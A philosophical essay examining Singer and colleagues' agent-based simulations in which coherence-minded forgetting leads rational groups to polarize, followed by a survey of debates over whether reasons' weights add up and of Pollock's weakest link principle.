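The first figure is a little too low because Singer and colleagues stopped runs after 100,000 steps, when 32 of the 1,000 had not finished. Weight-minded groups agree quickly because everyone keeps the same heavy reasons. The opinions of simple-minded agents who receive outside input never settle, but they drift without forming camps.

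Coherence-minded groups almost always split. In a separate batch of 1,000 runs of pure deliberation, only 45 groups agreed even on which side was right. The others formed two camps, and each grew more extreme and more uniform. When a group split, the smaller camp contained at least a fifth of the agents in 71 per cent of cases, and in 92 per cent with outside input.

New information from outside helps agents with unlimited memories to agree, but it drives camps of coherence-minded agents further apart. After 200 steps, the two camps' average opinions differed by roughly 35 in pure deliberation and roughly 60 with outside input. About 250 of the 500 reasons support each side, and the seven heaviest of those 250 together weigh about 32 on average. Two camps that each remembered only the seven heaviest reasons for their own side would therefore be about 63 apart. This suggests that, with outside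 input, each camp ends up with nearly the strongest possible case for its own side and forgets the case for the other.

The pattern held when Singer and colleagues varied the number of agents from 3 to 200, the number of reasons from 100 to 1,000 and the size of memory from 3 to 25. Even when agents could remember half of 100 reasons, 68.2 per cent of groups split in pure deliberation and 81.5 per cent split with outside input.

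### The argument that this kind of forgetting is rational

The simulations show that coherence-minded groups polarize. To conclude that *rational* groups can polarize, Singer and colleagues also have to argue that coherence-minded forgetting is rational. The main argument has five steps:

1. Agents with full memories have to forget something, and some ways of choosing what to forget are more rational than others.
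2. Other things being equal, agents should keep the more informative reasons. A juror who remembers barely relevant testimony about the defendant's upbringing and forgets an eyewitness has made a mistake, so random forgetting is not rational.
3. Weight-minded forgetting sometimes leads agents to a belief that they can already see is wrong and that rests on less evidence than they have now.
4. Rationality cannot require this if there is an alternative.
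5. There is an alternative, because coherence-minded forgetting never has this result.

Ada, the agent in the example for the third step, has room for four reasons. She remembers two reasons for P, with strengths of 6 and 7, and two against it, with strengths of 6 and 8, so she believes not-P with strength 1. She then learns a new reason of strength 5 for P. Her five reasons now favour P by 18 to 14, so she believes P with strength 4. But if she is weight-minded, she has to forget the new reason because it is the weakest, and she goes back to believing not-P. Ada can foresee that her future self will have what she now considers the wrong belief, and will also know less.

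If Ada were coherence-minded, she would forget the opposing reason of strength 6 and still believe P. The fifth step holds in general because forgetting an opposing reason can only strengthen a belief, and an agent with no opposing reasons can forget a supporting one without changing sides.

The first step is controversial, because people do not usually call forgetting irrational. In *Don't forget forgetting*, Singer, Bramson and colleagues (2019) reply to what they consider the best objection, that we cannot control what we forget. They argue that we cannot decide what to believe either, yet beliefs can be rational or irrational. We can also influence our memories indirectly, for example by repeating important facts or writing them down.

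Even if all five steps are correct, they show only that rationality does not require weight-minded forgetting. To support the coherence-minded rule itself, Singer and colleagues add that many philosophers value coherence among a person's beliefs, and that rational people treat some evidence as misleading. If you rationally believe that a suspect is innocent even though his fingerprints are on the murder weapon, you have to regard the fingerprints as misleading. It then seems sensible to forget apparently misleading reasons before others, starting with the least informative.

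But Ada's case also gives a reason to prefer weight-minded forgetting. Her five reasons together support P with strength 4. If she forgets the new reason, her opinion is −1, which is off by 5. If she forgets the opposing reason of weight 6, it is 18 − 8 = 10, which is off by 6. Forgetting a reason shifts the sum by that reason's weight, so weight-minded forgetting keeps the *strength* of an opinion as close as possible to what the full evidence supports. Ada's case favours coherence-minded forgetting only if being on the right side matters more than having the right degree of confidence. That may be true for a juror who has to vote, but it is less plausible for someone deciding how much to bet.

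A coherence-minded Ada can also foresee a shift in her opinion, because she knows that forgetting will make her more confident than her evidence warrants. Dorst (2023) explains in *Rational Polarization* that, on standard assumptions about rational belief, people cannot rationally expect their future rational opinion to move in a particular direction. Dorst is discussing learning, and goes on to reject those assumptions for evidence that is hard to interpret. But anyone who objects to weight-minded forgetting because Ada can predict its bad effect on her opinion should find this predictable overconfidence troubling too.

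### Objections and replies

One objection is that coherence-minded agents are simply biased. In research that began with a 1979 study by Lord, Ross and Lepper, people accepted evidence that fitted their existing views and dismissed evidence that did not. Singer and colleagues reply that their agents take in each new reason at full weight and decide what to forget only after working out what all their reasons support, so a strong enough reason can still change their minds. They give the same reply to a comparison with the dogmatism paradox, which Saul Kripke and Gilbert Harman made famous. In it, someone who knows that P is true concludes that any future evidence against P must be misleading and can be ignored.

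The reply is correct for a single new reason but less convincing for a series of them. Suppose an agent remembers seven reasons for P with a total weight of 10, and then hears, one at a time, six reasons against P, each with a weight of 3. After the first, the balance is still 7 in favour of P, so the agent forgets the new reason, which is the only one it has against P. The same happens with the other five. The agent has now heard reasons against P with a total weight of 18, and still believes P with strength 10. If it had heard all six together, the balance would have been −8.

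Singer and colleagues' standard considers only an agent's *current* reasons, so this agent still counts as rational. Dogramaci describes a related problem about forgetting in general. If people can make an irrational belief rational just by forgetting how they formed it, they can launder their beliefs. The agent in the example has done nothing obviously irrational at any one step, but its confidence depends on having discarded most of the evidence.

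An anonymous reviewer used an agent called Cada, who can remember only seven reasons, to raise a different problem. Cada remembers reasons weighing 10, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 for P and reasons weighing 7 and 6 against it, and then learns another reason for P weighing 0.5. If Cada is coherence-minded, she has to forget the 6 to keep the new 0.5, which seems wrong. Singer and colleagues respond that coherence is only one value among several, and they test two softer rules. Under the first, agents are weight-minded unless the strength of their belief is at least a quarter of the total weight of their reasons. Under the second, agents forget the weakest reason after doubling the weights on their own side. The first rule still produced splits in 68.4 per cent of runs with deliberation alone and 87.7 per cent of runs with outside input, and the second in 49.3 and 84.1 per cent.

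So polarization does not depend on the strict version of the rule. But the softer rules bring back the problem that Ada's case was meant to illustrate. After Ada learns the new reason, her belief has strength 4 and her reasons have a total weight of 32. The ratio is well below a quarter, so the first rule makes her weight-minded, and she forgets the 5 and changes sides. The second rule handles Ada correctly but fails in other cases. For example, someone who can remember only two reasons, and who has reasons of 3 and 1 for P and one of 3.5 against, would forget the 1, which counts as only 2 after doubling, and switch to not-P.

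One could avoid both problems by forgetting the weakest reason whose loss does not reverse the verdict. Ada would then forget the opposing reason of 6, and Cada would forget one of the reasons of 0.5. Singer and colleagues argue that any rule that gives some weight to coherence will lead to polarization in some cases, but they did not simulate this one, and how often it would do so is unknown.

Kopecky (2023), in *Argumentation-induced rational issue polarisation*, objects to the memory limit itself, because it is hard to imagine academics discussing a conference talk, or a patient talking to a doctor, with room for only seven reasons. The number seven comes from research on short-term memory, which people use to remember a phone number for a few seconds, but in debates they also draw on things they learned years ago. The jurors in *12 Angry Men* also look at their notes, which the model's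 agents cannot do.

The runs in which agents remembered half of all the reasons partly address the point about size, but not the point about notes. A group with a complete written record would be like a group with unlimited memory, and those groups always agree in the end. Kopecky still accepts that rational agents can polarize, and presents a different model in which they do so with perfect memories. Those agents exchange arguments with premises and conclusions, and they polarize more when they use arguments to fortify their own positions than when they argue from premises they share with others.

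There is also some evidence that coherence-minded forgetting makes groups less accurate. In *Don't forget forgetting*, Singer and colleagues simulate agents who exchange propositions. Sets of one to three propositions form weighted arguments. After 1,000 steps, weight-minded groups had a larger share of agents on the side favoured by all the propositions together than coherence-minded groups did. The difference was 4.4 percentage points when agents chose at random what to share, and 1.9 when they shared whatever best supported their own view. Singer and colleagues warn against drawing direct conclusions about individuals, because what is best for a group may not be best for its members. Still, the result is unwelcome for anyone who defends coherence-minded forgetting as a way of respecting one's evidence.

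### If only the strongest reason counts

Ada's problem arises because her three reasons for P add up. Singer and colleagues do not consider what would happen if she used the strongest-argument rule instead, under which each side is only as strong as its best reason. Her strongest reason for P has strength 7 and her strongest reason against it has strength 8, so she would believe not-P. Learning or forgetting the reason of strength 5 would not change this.

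This holds whatever the numbers are. Under the strongest-argument rule, the side with the heaviest reason wins, and an agent who forgets the lightest of several reasons still has the heaviest, unless they are all equal. Forgetting can change how strongly the agent holds its belief, if the forgotten reason was the only one against that belief, but it cannot change which side the agent is on. The third step of the argument is therefore false under this rule, and weight-minded forgetting does not have the flaw that was supposed to rule it out.

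Averaging would not remove the flaw, because the mean always favours the same side as the sum. The argument needs a rule that lets several lighter reasons together outweigh a heavier one, and addition is the simplest such rule.

The polarization also depends on adding up the weights of reasons. If the agents in a coherence-minded group went by their strongest reason instead, they would all end up on the same side. Any agent who has the group's heaviest reason at the start is on its side and never forgets it, because coherence-minded agents forget opposing reasons first and then the lightest on their own side. In each step of pure deliberation, there is at least a 1 in 350 chance that someone shares this reason (one of 50 agents, one of seven reasons), so on average it is shared within 350 steps. It is then every agent's heaviest reason, so they all take its side and stay there. With outside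 input, the group agrees once somebody has found and shared the heaviest of all 500 reasons.

So limited memory and coherence-minded forgetting are not enough to split these groups permanently. The agents must also combine their reasons in a way that lets a camp's many lighter reasons offset a heavier one. Someone who thinks that reasons add up would not count the agreement reached by the strongest-argument rule as a success, because the rule ignores most of the evidence.

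### What the simulations can establish

Singer and colleagues say they want to explain only how rational belief formation "could possibly" produce polarization. Simulations suit this aim because they can show that certain features of individuals are sufficient to produce a pattern in a group, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023) explains.

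People often assume that opponents who have heard all the same reasons as they have and still disagree must be irrational. This inference fails if it is merely possible for rational people to end up disagreeing in this way. But the simulations cannot show that the agents are rational. That claim depends on the argument about forgetting and on the assumption that reasons combine by addition.

According to Penn Today, the researchers suspect that similar processes may be at work in today's politics, but showing that a process is possible is not enough to explain actual political divisions. The robustness tests do not help much here because, as Šešelja points out in *Exploring Scientific Inquiry via Agent-Based Modeling*, a result can be stable under many changes to a model without the model being connected to any particular real-world phenomenon. Making that connection takes empirical information,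 in this case about whether people in debates really do forget weak opposing reasons first. Mäs and Flache tested their mechanism on students, but Singer and colleagues report no such experiment. Frey and Šešelja (2018), in *What Is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models*, take a stricter view of similar simulations of scientific communities, arguing that it is unwarranted to treat their results as information about actual science.

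The agents also cannot undercut one another's reasons, which is a serious limitation for a model inspired by a jury. In *12 Angry Men*, the jurors acquit because they find flaws in the evidence. One juror sees a duplicate of the supposedly unusual murder knife in a pawn shop, which makes the shop owner's testimony about the knife much less important. In the model, this discovery can only be a separate reason for innocence. A coherence-minded juror who believes the defendant is guilty may soon forget it, while the testimony keeps its full weight.

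The model in *Don't forget forgetting* can represent the discovery better. The testimony alone can support guilt, while the testimony and the pawn-shop knife together form an argument for innocence that cancels that support, but only for jurors who know about both. However, Singer and colleagues generated the arguments in those simulations at random, so it remains unclear whether two camps would still form if their members could systematically challenge each other's reasons.

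## Whether the weights of reasons can be added

Singer and colleagues' results depend on adding the weights of reasons, and philosophers disagree about whether they can be added. Most of the dispute concerns reasons for action, where examples are easier to judge, but the same questions arise for belief.

### The case for addition

In *How Do Reasons Accrue?* (2016), Nair states the additive principle for a pair of reasons. If one supports an act or belief with strength *m* and the other with strength *n*, then together they support it with strength *m* + *n*.

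The main evidence that the weights of reasons can be added is cases like the toll bridge, where only the film and the restaurant together are worth the toll. If the toll has a strength of 25, the film 20 and the restaurant 15, addition explains this, because 20 + 15 = 35, which is more than 25. Nair's example about belief has the same structure. You wonder what colour a certain bird's feathers are. A friend seems to remember reading in a textbook that they are black. You seem to remember both a nature documentary and a travel guide saying that they are white. Your friend's memory may be a better reason than either of yours but a worse reason than both of yours together.

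These cases count against two of addition's rivals. The strongest-argument rule gives the film and the restaurant a joint strength of 20, and averaging gives them 17.5, so on either rule you should stay at home. The cases support the claim that separate reasons can accumulate, but they don't show that strengths add. Any rule that combines 20 and 15 into more than 25 gives the right verdict, and nobody's intuitions about an evening out are precise enough to tell a joint strength of 35 from one of 30.

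### What the numbers would have to mean

In *“Adding Up” Reasons*, Nair separates two challenges that such cases raise. The first is to find and justify a way of representing the strengths of reasons that makes it meaningful to add them. The second is to explain why some sets of reasons are stronger than each of their members while others are not.

People can often say which of two reasons is stronger, but a ranking is not enough to add their strengths. Suppose two reasons for an act have strength 3 each and one reason against it has strength 5. The reasons for the act then outweigh the reason against it by 6 to 5. Squaring all three numbers preserves the ranking but changes the totals to 18 for and 25 against, which reverses the verdict. If the only facts about strength are facts about which reason is stronger, 3, 3 and 5 are no more accurate than 9, 9 and 25, and addition gives no definite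 answer.

The verdict in the five-reasons case is just as fragile. Squaring the weights turns the agent's belief in P into a tie, 12.25 to 12.25, and cubing them makes the agent believe not-P. The verdict therefore depends on assuming that a reason of weight 2.0 is four times as strong as one of weight 0.5, not merely stronger.

Nair thinks the best hope of justifying such assumptions is measurement theory, which studies when numbers can represent a quantity. Length is the standard example. We can lay rods end to end and compare the results. If these comparisons obey certain rules, we can assign numbers so that the length of two joined rods is the sum of their lengths, and we only have to choose the unit. One of the rules is that a longer rod stays longer than a shorter one when we extend both by the same amount.

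Having two reasons at once is the counterpart of joining two rods. The judgement that the film and the restaurant together outweigh the toll contains information that a ranking of the three does not. Enough judgements of this kind might determine the numbers, but they might also violate the rules for adding, and then no assignment of numbers would make the strengths additive. So cases could refute the additive principle even if nobody knows the numbers in advance.

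Giving every reason a number also implies that any two reasons are comparable, which many philosophers doubt. Nair suggests that one could assign sets of numbers instead. In the wider debate, Cian Dorr, Jacob Nebel and Jake Zuehl defended comparability in 2023, and Erik Carlson and Olle Risberg replied in defence of incomparability in 2024.

### Cases in which the sum is wrong

Suppose the film's only showing and the restaurant's only seating are at the same time. The film and the restaurant are each still a reason to cross the bridge, but together they are no stronger than the better one alone, so the trip is not worth the toll.

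The individual strengths are still 20 and 15, but the joint strength is now 20 instead of 35. No rule that takes only the individual strengths as input can get both cases right, whether it adds them, averages them or picks the largest. Most of the simulated agents described so far use a rule of this kind.

Adding weights fails in other ways too. In an example from the philosopher John Horty, two symptoms each suggest a different disease for which a certain drug is appropriate, but together they suggest a third disease for which it is not. Each symptom alone is a reason to give the drug, but the two together are no reason to give it, or even a reason against. A well-known case about jogging in heat and rain is similar. *Comparative Value and the Weight of Reasons* (Sher 2018) gives a case of double counting. The fact that a treatment would prolong your life by at least one year is a reason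 to take it, and so is the fact that it would prolong your life by at least two years. Adding the weights of these two reasons counts the first year twice.

There are also examples involving reasons for belief. Nair imagines that John and Bill dislike each other and avoid going to the same parties. Learning that John will attend this week's party is a strong reason to believe that exactly one of them will, and so is learning that Bill will attend. But the two facts together prove that belief false.

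*A dilemma for reasons additivity* (Keeling 2021) gives a practical version and shows that no choice of weights makes addition give the right result. A bomb goes off if exactly one of two switches is flipped. Two villains, unaware of each other, each plan to flip a different switch. We ought to panic if exactly one villain gets past the guards, but not if both do. For addition to imply that we ought to panic in the first case, each villain's success would have to outweigh everything that counts against panicking. But then the two successes together would also outweigh it, and addition would wrongly imply that we ought to panic if both get past.

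Keeling accepts that defenders of addition can answer such cases, for instance by saying that the real reason to panic is that the bomb will explode. The dilemma in the paper's title is meant to be harder to answer. Some acts are right if at least one of two factors is present, and others only if both are. Keeling's version of the additive model treats a factor's absence as an equally strong reason on the other side. If only the first factor is present, the total is *w*₁ − *w*₂, and if only the second is, it is *w*₂ − *w*₁. When either factor is enough, both totals must favour the act, and when both factors are needed, neither total may favour it. Since one total is the negative of the other, each requirement can be met only if both totals are zero. A tie would then have to count in favour of acting in the first kind of case and against it in the second.

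Keeling argues that no plausible change to the model avoids this. But the toll bridge suggests a reply. With a toll of 25, you should cross only if both the film and the restaurant are available, and with a toll of 10, either is enough. Addition gives both results because the toll counts against crossing whether or not either is available. The dilemma therefore seems to be a problem for addition only where nothing besides the two factors bears on the decision. Such decisions must be rare, since nearly every act takes some time or effort.

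### Counting only some of the reasons

The usual reply to the counterexamples is to restrict the principle. Some reasons derive from others. If you have promised to meet Mark for lunch downtown, and the train is the only way to get there, your reason to take the train derives from your reason to meet Mark. Nair proposes that only underived reasons add up. When the film and the dinner clash, your reasons to cross the bridge derive from your reasons to go to each of them, so the principle doesn't apply. If you would enjoy a film and have also promised to see it, both facts are underived reasons to see it, so they add up.

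The reasons to cross the bridge were derived even when you had time for both the film and dinner, so the restricted principle, though it avoids the counterexample, no longer explains the case that made addition attractive. Nair acknowledges this and suggests letting reasons for different acts add up if one can do both acts. If doing one makes the other harder, one could multiply the strength of the second reason by the probability of still managing the second act. With an even chance of getting to dinner after the film, the joint strength is 20 + ½ × 15 = 27.5, just enough to justify the toll. The formula gives 35 when you are certain to manage both and 20 when you can't, so it fits both versions of the story. Nair offers it only as a next step, and it doesn't obviously help with Horty's symptoms.

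Maguire and Snedegar (2020), in *Normative metaphysics for accountants*, concentrate on reasons that overlap. You could give a good explanation of why you gave a dog called Pearl a treat by saying that it would make her very happy, that it would make her happy, or that it would make a sentient creature happy. But if her cholesterol is a slightly stronger reason against the treat, you can't outweigh it by citing all three facts. Maguire and Snedegar say that only one of them is *load-bearing*, meaning that it contributes weight of its own, and the others are reasons only because of their relation to it. They add that people rarely double-count like this in practice. Someone listing the pros and cons of a toy letterbox wouldn't enter both "red" and "bright red", unless they also liked bright things.

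It isn't always possible to pick out one reason as the basic one. That shooting Vic would cause him pain is a reason not to do it, and so is the fact that it would cause him severe pain. Tucker (2022), in *A Holist Balance Scale*, regards both as basic, because neither is a reason only because of the other. Tucker proposes adding their weights and subtracting whatever has been counted twice. Physical weights can be added in the same way when parts overlap. If a phone's weight is evenly spread, its top 60 per cent and bottom 60 per cent share the middle 20 per cent, so the whole phone weighs 60 + 60 − 20 = 100 per cent.

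With phones, we can measure the overlap separately, but the obvious way to find the overlap between two reasons is to ask how strong they are together and compare that with the sum of their individual strengths. The principle would then be true by definition and could not predict anything. Tucker replies, in effect, that a substantive moral theory must specify the basic reasons and where they overlap. That is reasonable, but it means we can't apply the principle until we have such a theory.

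This restriction is a problem for models of debate, because people in real debates constantly give one another derived and overlapping reasons. A program that adds up the reasons its agents have heard therefore applies the principle in cases where the principle's defenders say it fails. In the five-reasons case, if A, B and C all repeat one witness, they contain only one independent reason. The total for P then falls from 6.5 to 2.5, and the agent ought to believe not-P.

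### Letting context set the weights

Jonathan Dancy rejects the comparison with a kitchen scale altogether. A kilogram of butter weighs a kilogram whatever else is in the pan, but Dancy thinks a fact that is a reason in one situation may be a stronger or weaker reason in another, no reason at all, or even a reason for the opposite. This view is called holism. The opposing view, atomism, is that a reason always keeps its direction and strength.

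The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* gives several of Dancy's examples. Having promised to do something is normally a reason to do it, but perhaps not if somebody forced you to promise. That people would enjoy something is normally a reason to help them do it, but not if what they enjoy is humiliating others. Someone's need for help is a stronger reason for you to help if nobody else is around.

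Dancy also holds that the weights in a given situation need not combine by addition. Berker (2007), in *The Particular and the General*, treats this as a separate claim. If reasons determine verdicts at all, some function from their weights to verdicts must exist, even if reasons seem to combine differently in different situations. For example, a rule that adds two numbers if both are even and multiplies them otherwise is still a single function. On Berker's reading, Dancy and other *particularists* deny that anyone could write the function down in a finite formula.

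Berker argues that the particularists' examples don't support this denial, since they show at most that reasons change strength or direction. Berker also argues that the denial undermines the particularists' own notion of a reason. They assume that what we ought to do depends on how reasons weigh against each other. If nobody could ever state how the weights combine, it is hard to see what it means to say that a fact weighs in favour of an act. Andrea Lechler has since defended particularists against this charge. Even if Berker is right, the argument supports only the claim that some statable rule exists, and that rule might not be addition.

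Tucker accepts holism, the view that a reason's weight can depend on context, but holds that the weights can be added once context has fixed them. Physical weight works the same way. Three children weigh less in space than at home, but in both places their combined weight is the sum of their individual weights. Tucker also responds to an apparent counterexample to addition. Suppose that an act would benefit Bert and Ernie. Benefiting either of them alone has a weight of 10, but benefiting both has a weight of 18 rather than 20, because each further benefit matters a little less. Tucker answers that each benefit reduces the other's weight to 9, and 9 + 9 = 18.

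Dalia Drai objected that this move is too easy, because a holist can explain away any counterexample by choosing suitable weights. Tucker replies that the explanation must hold across many cases, so a factor that reduces a reason's weight in one case should also do so in similar cases. Philosophers can infer weights from clear judgements about which acts are permissible, much as physicists infer the behaviour of electrons from what they can observe.

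This answers the charge that holists can say whatever they like, but they still have much freedom in choosing the weights. In the Bert and Ernie example, weights of 10 and 8 would add up to 18 just as well as 9 and 9. Addition here only divides a known total between the reasons, and the explanation of the total is whatever theory predicts how much each benefit reduces the other.

To simulate Tucker's proposal, a program would have to recalculate an agent's weights whenever the agent learned or forgot something. An agent who forgot about Bert would have to raise the weight of Ernie's benefit from 9 to 10. Singer and colleagues' agents cannot do this because their reasons have fixed weights.

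Holism matters for beliefs as well. Normally, the fact that something looks red is a reason to believe it is red. Dancy imagines someone who believes they have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue. In Dancy's view, the red appearance is then a reason to believe the thing is blue, and no reason at all to believe it is red. Berker points out that one could instead agree with James Pryor that the appearance is still a reason to believe the thing is red, but that a stronger reason outweighs it. A program with fixed weights can represent only Pryor's version. Berker also mentions reasons that seem not to depend on context. For example, the fact that 19 times 23 equals 437 is presumably always a reason to believe 437 is not prime.

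### Deriving weights from value

Sher takes a different approach and calculates the weights of reasons from probabilities and the values of outcomes. Schwarz, in *Sher on the weight of reasons*, explains the central idea. A reason is always a reason for one act as opposed to another. Its weight is the amount by which learning it would raise the expected advantage of the first act over the second:

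weight of *R* for *A* over *B* = (expected value of *A* minus *B*, given *R*) − (expected value of *A* minus *B*)

The comparison with a second act is needed because some good news has nothing to do with the choice. Learning that you will win the lottery improves the prospect of getting a coffee, since you will then be a lottery winner with a coffee. But the news is no reason to get the coffee, because it improves the prospect of staying in your office by the same amount.

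To apply the definition to the bridge, suppose you don't yet know whether the film is showing or the restaurant is open, and each has an independent chance of one half. The film is worth 20 to you and the restaurant 15. If you can do both, crossing is worth 17.5 on average before the toll. Learning that the film is showing raises this to 27.5, so this reason has a weight of 10. The table gives the other weights, calculated in the same way.

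| What you learn | Weight if you can do both | Weight if they clash |
|---|---|---|
| The film is showing | 10 | 6.25 |
| The restaurant is open | 7.5 | 3.75 |
| Both | 17.5 | 6.25 |

The weights add up in the first column but not in the second, where the restaurant is worth nothing extra once you know that you can see the film. Sher calls two reasons independent if learning one leaves the weight of the other unchanged, and proves that the weights of independent reasons add. If two reasons are not independent, their combined weight is the weight of the first plus the weight that the second has once the first is known.

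This also solves the problem of the treatment. Suppose it is equally likely to prolong your life by zero, one or two years, so that you expect one year on average. Learning that you will gain at least one year raises the average from 1 to 1.5, so this reason has a weight of 0.5. Learning from the start that you will gain at least two raises it from 1 to 2, so that reason has a weight of 1. These weights add up to 1.5, but both facts together raise the average by only 1. If you already know that you will gain at least one year, learning that you will gain at least two raises the average by only 0.5, from 1.5 to 2. The weights then add up to the correct total of 1.

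So Sher has an answer to both of Nair's challenges, at least for reasons for action. The numbers come from probabilities and values, and independence determines which reasons have weights that can be added. For belief, Nair gives a similar answer based on probability alone. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* mentions a related result by Ralph Wedgwood, who uses principles from decision theory to argue for something like a restricted additive principle.

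A drawback of Sher's definition is that a reason's weight depends on how surprising the reason is. In the bridge example, the film has a weight of 10 rather than 20 because you already expected it with a probability of one half. If you were certain of the toll from the start, it has no weight, even though it is the main reason to stay at home. Schwarz objects that the wrongness of murder is surely a very strong reason not to murder, but on Sher's definition it can be strong only if it is improbable that murder is wrong.

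Sher responds that the relevant probabilities are "deliberative" ones, which need not match what the person believes, and accepts that the deliberative probability that murder is wrong must be close to zero. Schwarz finds this bizarre, because even someone who set aside all information about the world would have no grounds to become nearly certain that murder is not wrong. Worse, if we choose the probabilities to give the right weights, we can no longer use them to discover the weights or to check whether two reasons are independent.

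The objection is serious if a weight is supposed to measure how much a reason matters, but less so if it measures how much a piece of news should change a decision, which is closer to what happens in a debate. The model still gives the right verdicts about the bridge. Once you know everything, crossing is worth 35 − 25 = 10 more than staying at home if you can do both, and 5 less if you can't. But these verdicts come directly from the values of the outcomes, so anyone who knows those values doesn't need to add up the weights of reasons.

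### Arguments that mention both sides

Scholars of argumentation have a parallel dispute about *conductive arguments*, a term the philosopher Carl Wellman introduced in 1971. A conductive argument draws its conclusion by weighing separate considerations, without claiming to prove it and without generalizing from observed cases. In one of Wellman's examples, you ought to take your son to the cinema because the film is ideal for children and will be gone tomorrow, even though the lawn needs mowing. The two considerations in favour are convergent, and the lawn counts against going. Trudy Govier later developed the idea and brought it into the teaching of critical thinking.

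Critics question whether the point about the lawn can be part of the argument, since premises are supposed to support the conclusion and this one counts against it. Jonathan Adler argued in 2013 that conductive arguments in this sense are impossible. His reasoning is roughly that someone who accepts a conclusion without qualification cannot also think the opposing consideration still reduces the support for it.

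Adler's point is more plausible for belief than for action. Once the jurors have concluded that the defendant is innocent, they have to treat the evidence of guilt as misleading, as Singer and colleagues also say in defence of coherence-minded forgetting. But an outweighed reason for action can remain a perfectly good reason. The lawn still needs mowing after you have rightly decided to go to the cinema, and you may have to do it tomorrow. Someone can also accept a conclusion outright while admitting that the case for it would have been stronger without the objection, and subtracting the objection's weight requires only that admission.

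Calling an argument conductive does not explain how to weigh the considerations in it. If two reasons of strength 3 oppose one of strength 5, a defender of conductive arguments must explain what the numbers mean, as Nair must. If the film is ideal for children *because* it is a cartoon, listing both facts would count one reason twice.

### Two weights for each reason

All the rules so far give each reason a single weight. Philosophers who study reasons for action have recently questioned this. Suppose you could save a child from a burning building, but you would be severely burned. Saving the child would be better, yet most people think you are permitted to stay outside. This is hard to explain if each reason has a single weight, because you would then be required to do whatever the stronger reason supports, whether that is saving the child or avoiding the burns.

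Following Josh Gert, many philosophers now distinguish a reason's *justifying weight*, how good it is at making an act permissible, from its *requiring weight*, how good it is at making the alternatives impermissible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a choice between saving a child and staying outside to avoid severe burns. Avoiding the burns has a justifying weight of 500 but a requiring weight of only 5, while saving the child has 100 of each. An act is permissible if its justifying weight is at least as great as the requiring weight of the alternative. Staying outside is permissible because 500 exceeds 100, and saving the child is permissible because 100 exceeds 5.

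Tucker's *The Weight of Reasons* (2025) defends an account of this kind that uses two scales instead of one. One scale determines whether an act is permissible, and the other whether it is permissible not to do it. Sergio Tenenbaum has objected that such reasons would let people switch arbitrarily between options. The two weights alone also don't explain why saving the child is *better*. Some philosophers say that the act with more requiring weight is better, while others, such as Holly Smith (2024), add a third kind of weight to explain this.

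According to the *Stanford Encyclopedia*, Tucker still holds that fundamental reasons that don't overlap always combine by addition, so long as whatever affects their weights is held fixed. But there are now several sums, which can't be reduced to one number without losing information. For example, an agent whose opinion is a single point on a scale from strongly against to strongly in favour can be undecided between saving the child and staying outside, but cannot hold that both are permissible and one is better.

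A reason's weight may also depend on which alternatives are being compared. In a case by Frances Kamm, you have promised to meet a friend at a café when you see the child in the burning building. You may stand and watch rather than suffer severe burns, but you may not stand and watch rather than keep your promise. Avoiding burns is a strong reason to stand and watch instead of saving the child, but no reason to do so instead of going to the café, where you wouldn't get burned either. This doesn't matter in a debate with only two options, but a committee choosing among three candidates may need a different weight for each comparison.

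These complications matter less for debates about what is true. Epistemologists rarely accept that the same evidence can permit either believing a claim or not believing it, so they have less need for a separate justifying weight. One scale is therefore more likely to be enough for a model of jurors deciding whether a defendant is guilty than for a model of people deciding what to do.

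## The weakest link principle within a single argument

Disputes about whether the weights of reasons add up usually take each weight as given. But many reasons are small arguments whose strength depends on their parts. A juror who treats the murder knife as a reason to believe that the defendant is guilty relies on the shop owner's word that the defendant bought it, and assumes that he still had it on the night of the murder. The weakest link principle is a rule for combining the reliability of such parts.

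### The lowest number in the chain

Pollock defines the strength of an argument as the degree to which it would justify its conclusion if there were no arguments against any of its steps. By the weakest link principle, this equals the lowest number anywhere in the argument, counting the degrees of justification of its premises (*j*₁ to *j*ₙ) and the strengths of its defeasible reasons (*r*₁ to *r*ₘ), which are the ones that further information could defeat:

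strength = min(*j*₁, …, *j*ₙ, *r*₁, …, *r*ₘ)

Suppose the juror is almost sure of having heard the shop owner say that he sold the knife to the defendant (0.99). The step from his statement to the sale has a strength of 0.7, and the step from the sale to the defendant's having the knife that night has a strength of 0.8. The argument then has a strength of 0.7, the lowest of the three numbers. Multiplying them, as one would with independent probabilities, gives about 0.55.

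The juror now learns that the defendant never lent the knife to anyone, which raises the last step from 0.8 to 0.95. The product rises to 0.66, but the minimum stays at 0.7. *Intrinsic Argument Strength in Structured Argumentation* (2021) studies conditions that a measure of strength might satisfy. One is that if two arguments share the same supporting steps, all with some strength, the one with the stronger final inference should be stronger overall. The weakest link principle violates this condition here.

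The weakest link principle only requires ranking premises and inferences on a common scale, so it needs much less numerical information than addition does. For example, squaring every number in an argument never changes which link is weakest, but it can change which of two sums is larger.

### The engineer's girder

Pollock's case for the principle begins with deductive arguments:

1. People can be justified in believing something that they have deduced from many uncertain premises. An engineer building a bridge, for example, will readily use 100 independent measurements to calculate the size of a girder.
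2. If degrees of justification worked like probabilities, this would be impossible. When 100 independent premises each have a probability of 0.99, the probability that they are all true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37.
3. So degrees of justification do not work like probabilities.
4. If deduction always leads from justified beliefs to justified beliefs, using more premises cannot reduce the support for the conclusion. The conclusion must be at least as well justified as the weakest premise.

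The fourth step moves from treating justification as yes-or-no to treating it as a matter of degree. In *Defeasible Reasoning and Degrees of Justification*, a posthumous paper from 2010, Pollock remarks that how much justification counts as enough depends on the context, which helps to support this step. If deduction preserves justification wherever the threshold lies, one can set the threshold at the weakest premise's degree of justification, and the conclusion must then be justified to at least that degree.

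This shows only that the conclusion is *at least* as strong as the weakest premise. The other half of the principle, that it is no stronger, is much older. *Weakest link, prioritized default logic and principles in argumentation* (Pardo, Yu and colleagues, 2025) quotes the philosopher Thomas Reid, who wrote in 1786 that the evidence for the last conclusion in a chain can be "no greater than that of the weakest link". Reid's limit also holds for the probability of a conjunction, since "P and Q" is never more probable than the less probable of the two. But adding uncertain premises can lower that probability further, even when none of them is the weakest.

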